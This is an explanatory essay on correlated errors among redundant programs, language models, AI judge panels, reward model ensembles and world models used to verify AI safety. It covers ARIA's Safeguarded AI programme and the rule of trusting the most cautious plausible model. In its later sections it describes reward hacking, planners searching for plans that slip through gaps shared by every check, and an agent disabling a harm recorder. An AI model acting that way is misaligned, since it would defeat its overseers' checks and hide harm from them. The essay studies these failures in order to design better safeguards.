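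Littlewood and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect some benefit from using different methods, but they see no way at present to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. The second method may also produce worse programs, which can outweigh the gain from diversity. Airbus required the teams that wrote the A320's flight control software to use different methods. Boeing decided against separate versions for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted their communication with system engineers, and that communication protects against mistakes in the requirements.

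### The experiment repeated with AI agents

AI coding agents have made extra versions of a program easier to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case test.

On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using a different language often made no difference. Among the 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and both had failures, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

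Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far too big. If the points lie almost in a line, for example, the circle through them is very large, while the diameter of the smallest circle that contains them is just the distance between the outer two.

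Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. One very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and the other two programs in any group could usually outvote it. Voting helped much less against the common mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs. Ron and colleagues still consider the method worthwhile because 68% of the possible groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

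### Reward models with a common origin

People can inspect the programs that coding agents write. It is harder to see why the learned models themselves make the same mistake, but researchers can vary how much of their training two models share.

An early test of this kind used reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score a language model's answers. A language model trained to earn high scores may learn to produce answers that score well without being good. Averaging several reward models should help if each has different weaknesses. In 2023 Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of reward models that shared a pretraining run, the long first stage of training on general text, with ensembles of reward models pretrained separately. The separately pretrained ensembles worked better, but neither kind eliminated the problem, because all the reward models in an ensemble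 sometimes made similar errors.

Shared errors do more damage in a reward ensemble than in the missile experiment, where the inputs were random. Training a language model against the ensemble in effect searches for answers that the ensemble scores too highly, so even a rare shared error may affect many answers.

### Wrong answers that language models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) later examined models trained by different companies in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on the public leaderboard HELM and 349 on Hugging Face's public leaderboard. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both had got wrong, since two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

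| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |
| Increase if both models come from the same company | 2 points | 7 points |
| Increase if both have the same base architecture | not available | 8 points |

A random-choice baseline underestimates how often even independent models would give the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more likely than others. But these shared errors still matter because they make a vote among the models fail.

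Accuracy also predicted agreement on wrong answers. On HELM, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more agreement, and the association was stronger when the other model was also accurate. This held after controlling for the developer and, where known, the architecture. One possible reason is that better models no longer make the easy, haphazard mistakes, so the mistakes they still make are the ones that are hard to avoid. Some questions may also have a faulty answer key, in which case good models should agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong.

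Known relationships between models did not explain all of their shared errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. The researchers also found that a model used to grade others overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes.

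### Panels of models as judges

Developers often ask several language models to judge an answer and take the majority view. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Putting this into the formula for the effective number of climate models gives

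n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member on 71.8%. If the judges had the same individual error rates but erred independently, the panel would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 91% of the time.

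Kohli also checked whether the judges were failing on the items that people find hard, measuring difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed. Difficulty for people explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with a finer grouping of the items. The difficulty model can still apply, because items that are hard for language models may not be hard for people, but human disagreement is a poor guide to where a panel will fail. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

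A vote among models can even do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, while the best of them scored 90.5% alone. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not show which one. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The gap between models and humans is therefore better evidence than the 0.77 alone that the models are not independent, but only if the human forecasters faced similar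 questions.

Choosing judges from different model families helps a little. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, some of which were the same model with a different prompt. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so a judge from a new family adds more than a new prompt does. The whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. If every judge came from a different family and the correlation stayed at 0.34, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only about three independent votes.

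## Checking an AI system against several world models

Some AI safety researchers want a mathematical proof that an AI system will not cause certain kinds of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says such a proof needs a safety specification, which states which outcomes are acceptable, and a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

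For a self-driving car, the specification might rule out collisions, and the world model would describe roads, weather, vehicles and pedestrians. Where feasible, the model should over-approximate reality, which means allowing everything that could happen and more. If pedestrians never exceed 10 metres per second, a proof that covers any speed up to 12 also covers them.

The definition allows a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over many. If several are used, they may all leave out the same thing, as the models in a climate ensemble may.

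### Cheap proofs and uncertain models

Formal proofs have already made some software very secure. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), cites seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into other verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. A software proof does not cover such an attack if its world model assumes that the hardware works as designed.

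*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists what a proof depends on: the property, the model, the assumptions, the simplifications and the match between the formal description and the deployed system. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for an imperfect match. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

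(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of one in 10,000, that is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000. Someone has to estimate ε from evidence about the model, because the proof does not supply it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that good predictions are not enough for this. Climate models have the same difficulty, since their accuracy today is a weak guide to their projected warming.

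AI is making the proofs themselves much less work to produce. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person used a fleet of AI agents to verify a complete system, from application to chip design, in five weeks. The author is a specialist in formal methods and does not claim that others could repeat this. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple says that a trusted proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

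A proof checker cannot verify that the world model describes the world or that the specification expresses what people meant, so a valid proof of the wrong specification gives false assurance. Ammann therefore expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations of ordinary language into formal specifications usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning.

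### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". By May 2026 Ammann, who now directs the programme, thought timely international agreement on this was less likely. The programme had also moved £18 million from training specialised AI to tools for modelling and proof, because general AI models were improving faster than expected.

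ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's funding at £59 million and lists eight new cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. ARIA has cancelled a planned second round of projects on software that controls physical systems, such as power grids, but the first-round projects will run to their scheduled end.

Cybersecurity is probably an easier place to start, because engineers designed the systems and can document them. Starting there leaves the harder problem of modelling people, markets and ecosystems largely untested. ARIA has funded some of the theory for this problem, and according to its *Funded projects*, its theory teams are designing languages for world models that can represent different sources of uncertainty and over-approximate a wide range of domains.

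### Requiring safety in every model

Suppose an AI proposes an action and four world models assess it. Each model's weight is the probability that it is right, given the data so far. The figures are invented.

| Model | Weight | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.2% |
| C | 8% | 5% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The strictest rule allows an action only if every model puts the chance of harm below some limit ε:

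Pᵢ(harm) ≤ ε for every model i

Model D would block this action at any reasonable limit. The guarantee holds if at least one model is accurate or over-approximates reality, and nobody needs to know which one or agree on the weights. However, a single far-fetched model can block a useful action, and adding models can only shorten the list of permitted actions.

A plan also has to work when the system does not know which model is right. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives an example with two equally likely models, in which the way back from a certain place is through a different exit in each. Both models contain a safe return, but a robot that does not know which model is right cannot count on finding it. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) reports that the smallest plan that succeeds in every model may need memory that grows exponentially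 with the number of models.

### Averaging over the models

A more permissive rule limits the weighted average:

Σ wᵢPᵢ(harm) ≤ ε

In the example the average is 2.3%, so the action would pass a limit of ε = 2.5%. If the weights are accurate probabilities, the limit holds on average over many decisions, but it may not hold in the actual world. If D is the true model, the action passes despite a 90% chance of harm. More generally, the true model's contribution to the average cannot exceed ε, so the probability of harm it predicts can be as high as ε divided by its weight.

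Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, prove that averaging and the every-model rule agree when a plan must succeed with probability 1 and every model has some weight, because any chance of failure in any model would pull the average below 1. They also prove that the best success rate a planner can guarantee in the worst model equals the lowest average it could face under any choice of weights, so someone who distrusts all weights ends up with the every-model rule.

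Averaging the models themselves, instead of the results of checking the system against each one, can hide a danger. Suppose a fire door always opens in one model and never opens in another, and both models are equally likely. In the averaged model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so at least one of ten attempts will almost always succeed. In fact, there is a 50% chance that the door will never open. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* contains a similar case, in which a plan is unsafe given the two models but safe in their average.

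### Trusting the most cautious plausible model

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct. A vote could overrule the member who is right, while always following the most pessimistic member would let anyone with a baseless theory veto an action. They propose a rule between these two, which is to follow the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible given the data.

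The rule ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The upper bound is the highest chance of harm that any remaining model predicts. With α = 5%, model C stays because 8/98 is about 8%, but model D drops out at 2%. Of the remaining models, C predicts the highest chance of harm, 5%, so the bound is 5%.

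The bound holds at all times with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

α < δ × P(true theory)

where P is the weight of the true theory before any data arrive. If the four models started out equally likely, an α of 5% gives only about 80% confidence. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.25%, which readmits D and raises the bound to 90%. With 1,000 equally likely theories, α would have to be below 0.001%. More confidence, or more candidate theories, therefore means more caution.

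A simpler version picks the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm, which in this example is D. Its guarantee assumes that observations are independent and come from an unchanging source. The guarantee also holds only after enough data, and the theorem gives no figure for how much that is.

Bengio and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout is too large. The player had to work out which of 1,024 hidden patterns governed the payouts. When α was near zero, the rule rejected almost every action, so the player seldom died but won little, whereas near one it rejected few actions and the player died often. Intermediate values performed much like averaging.

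The true pattern was always among the 1,024 candidates, as the theorems require. Nobody can assume that a set of world models includes the true theory. If it is missing, the weights concentrate on the candidates that best predict the observations, and those may omit a hazard that has not yet occurred. Climate scientists already face this problem, since every climate model is known to be wrong in some respect.

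### When a planner searches for what passes

In practice an AI would search through many plans for one that passes the check and scores well, rather than check an action it was given. Suppose 1,000 plans pass the check against three world models, but ten of them are unsafe because of a hazard that all three models omit. A plan chosen at random from the 1,000 has a 1% chance of being unsafe. But if those ten have the highest scores, an AI that compares all 1,000 and picks the highest-scoring plan will always pick an unsafe one.

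Even a more limited search increases the risk of choosing an unsafe plan. If the planner compares ten randomly drawn plans and takes the best, it picks an unsafe one about 10% of the time. With 100 plans, it does so about 65% of the time.

The danger depends on whether unsafe plans tend to score well. If score and hazard are unrelated, searching leaves the risk at 1%, and if unsafe plans score badly, searching lowers it. But there is reason to expect unsafe plans to score well. A model that omits a hazard also omits the benefit of avoiding it, so a plan that skips an apparently pointless cooling step will score better than one that includes it.

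Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a similar search, in which a language model writes K answers and several AI judges select the best. Let v be the variance of the panel's average error, which depends on the number of judges and the correlation between their errors just as it does for an ensemble of climate models. If large errors are about as rare as under a bell curve, the panel overrates the selected answer on average by at most

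√(2v ln K)

plus any constant bias. With 1,000 answers, a typical error of 1 for each judge and a correlation of 0.4, this limit is 3.7 for one judge, 2.9 for three and 2.4 for an unlimited number. More judges help up to a point, but the limit keeps rising as the search widens. It rises slowly, which is reassuring when errors are small and graded. The ten unsafe plans are a different case, since each involves one large error that all the models share.

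An error that the judges share doesn't show up in their disagreement, just as an error that climate models share doesn't show up in their spread. Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting a shared error requires an outside measure of quality or some further assumption.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues reach a compatible result for training in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026). They prove that averaging reward models brings training closer to the ideal if the models' errors are unbiased, but not if the models share errors. This helps explain why Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. These results concern judges and reward models. Extending them to world models is an inference, though the mechanism looks the same.

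One remedy we can infer is to search less hard. Choosing at random among the plans that pass would bring the risk in the example back to 1%, but would lower the average score. For a related reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, leaving it nothing further to optimise. Such specifications help only if the system has no other score to maximise.

An agent might also attack the check directly. Bengio and colleagues point out that "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well while the recording works properly. An agent that learned to disable the recorder could do harm that never enters the data. They suggest counting such tampering as harm, so that an agent guided by the cautious theory would avoid the first attempt. They still list as an open problem how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

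### Why several models can still beat one

Using several models can still be safer than relying on one, even when they share omissions. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of omitting a particular hazard. If omissions were independent, all three of three models would omit it 0.1% of the time. If a common cause instead makes all three omit it 5% of the time, the risk is about 50 times higher than in the independent case, but still about half the risk of using one model.

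Forecasts of COVID-19 show a similar pattern. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that the ensemble used by the US Centers for Disease Control had errors about 34% smaller than a simple baseline, compared with 13% for the median model. The paper puts the ideal improvement at 97% for 28 unbiased models with uncorrelated errors. That figure appears to come from dividing the typical error by 28. The usual rule is to divide by the square root of 28, which gives about 82%. By either figure, correlated errors and bias kept the ensemble well short of the ideal, but it still did better than a typical member. Voting also cut failures sharply in the 1986 missile experiment.

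Another advantage of the every-model rule is that adding a model can never allow a plan that the others would have blocked. Using several models could still leave people worse off if developers made each one cruder in order to build them all, or if someone tried a riskier plan because it had passed all three models.

### Which climate practices would transfer

What climate practice implies for AI world models is a matter of inference, except where a named source supports the point.

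The common protocol used in climate model comparisons looks easy to copy. Each team's model would receive the same plans, starting conditions and definition of harm, so any disagreement would have to come from the models. A shared modelling language like the one ARIA is funding would help. But an error in a shared input affects every model that uses it, as with CMIP7's faulty input files. A mistake in the safety specification would likewise affect every proof, and every model would omit any hazard that the language could not express.

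Recording the models' ancestry matters most when their predictions are averaged. If one of three models predicts a 3% chance of harm and the other two predict none, the average is 1%. Adding three copies of a model that predicts no harm lowers the average to 0.5%. Under the every-model rule, copies add work but don't weaken the check. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as programs. The records should then include which language model wrote each program and from what material. Ancestry records would still miss some dependence between models, because unrelated teams can fail on the same hard cases.

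Withheld-model tests should transfer well and could be more demanding than in climate science. Researchers would set one world model aside, let the planner search for plans that pass the others, and count how many cause harm in the withheld model. This would show how strongly the search exploits gaps that the models don't all share. Like climate science's perfect-model test, it can't detect gaps that every model shares. In the example of 1,000 plans, all ten unsafe plans would pass whichever model was withheld, so the researchers would count no failures.

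Retesting approved plans on world models that other teams build later would partly address the problem. Several emergent constraints that looked sound in CMIP5 failed a similar test in CMIP6. If AI writes the world models, new ones might be ready within weeks, whereas a CMIP phase takes years. The planner must not use these reserve models in its search, or it will find their gaps as well.

Other lines of evidence did the most to improve the assessed range for climate sensitivity, and they will probably be the hardest to reproduce for an AI system. Engineers can collect accident records and run physical trials for a warehouse robot, but there is no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened. Afrin and Shihab's requirement for an outside measure applies here. They recommend using two with unrelated errors, ideally based on different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a separate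 judge.

### Feedback, physical laws and an environment that reacts

World models have one clear advantage over climate models: many of their predictions can be checked within seconds. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a model on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery patch that made the car 50% faster. Disagreement among an ensemble of predictions, a standard warning signal, stayed low even though the predictions were wrong, and the car crashed with every other safety system they compared. Their own method compares each prediction with what the car observes next. As the errors grow, it considers a wider range of possible states and judges safety by the worst of them. With this method, the car steered away in time.

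Ammann's plan also includes checking observations against the world model while a system runs. This can catch an error that all the models share, which comparing the models cannot, but only if the error shows up before the damage is done. Cao and Bansal's guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the allowed range, not how often the car crashes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls run-time monitoring the most mature approach, but says its guarantees cover only one or a few steps ahead. It also describes a study in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably make the completed task safe. When harm builds up slowly or cannot be undone, a planner has much the same problem as someone projecting the climate of 2100, because observations may reveal a model's error too late.

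Climate models also share a core of well-tested physics. Conservation of energy limits how far they can go wrong together on global temperature, but no comparable law governs the behaviour of customers or governments. Dalrymple and colleagues propose describing people by a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. This avoids predicting what anyone will do, but it can demand extreme caution. For example, a car that must be safe even if any pedestrian may leap in front of it at any moment could hardly drive at all.

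They also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. If an AI could reliably carry out complicated plans, they argue, that would show that accurate world models are possible. This is a fair point about what could exist, but the accurate model might be inside the AI, in a form nobody can inspect, while the verifier works with a poorer one.

Finally, people and other AI systems adapt to what an AI does, whereas clouds do not respond to published climate projections. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations. A set of world models could therefore pass every test on past data and all become wrong after deployment, because the AI system they were used to approve had changed how people behave.
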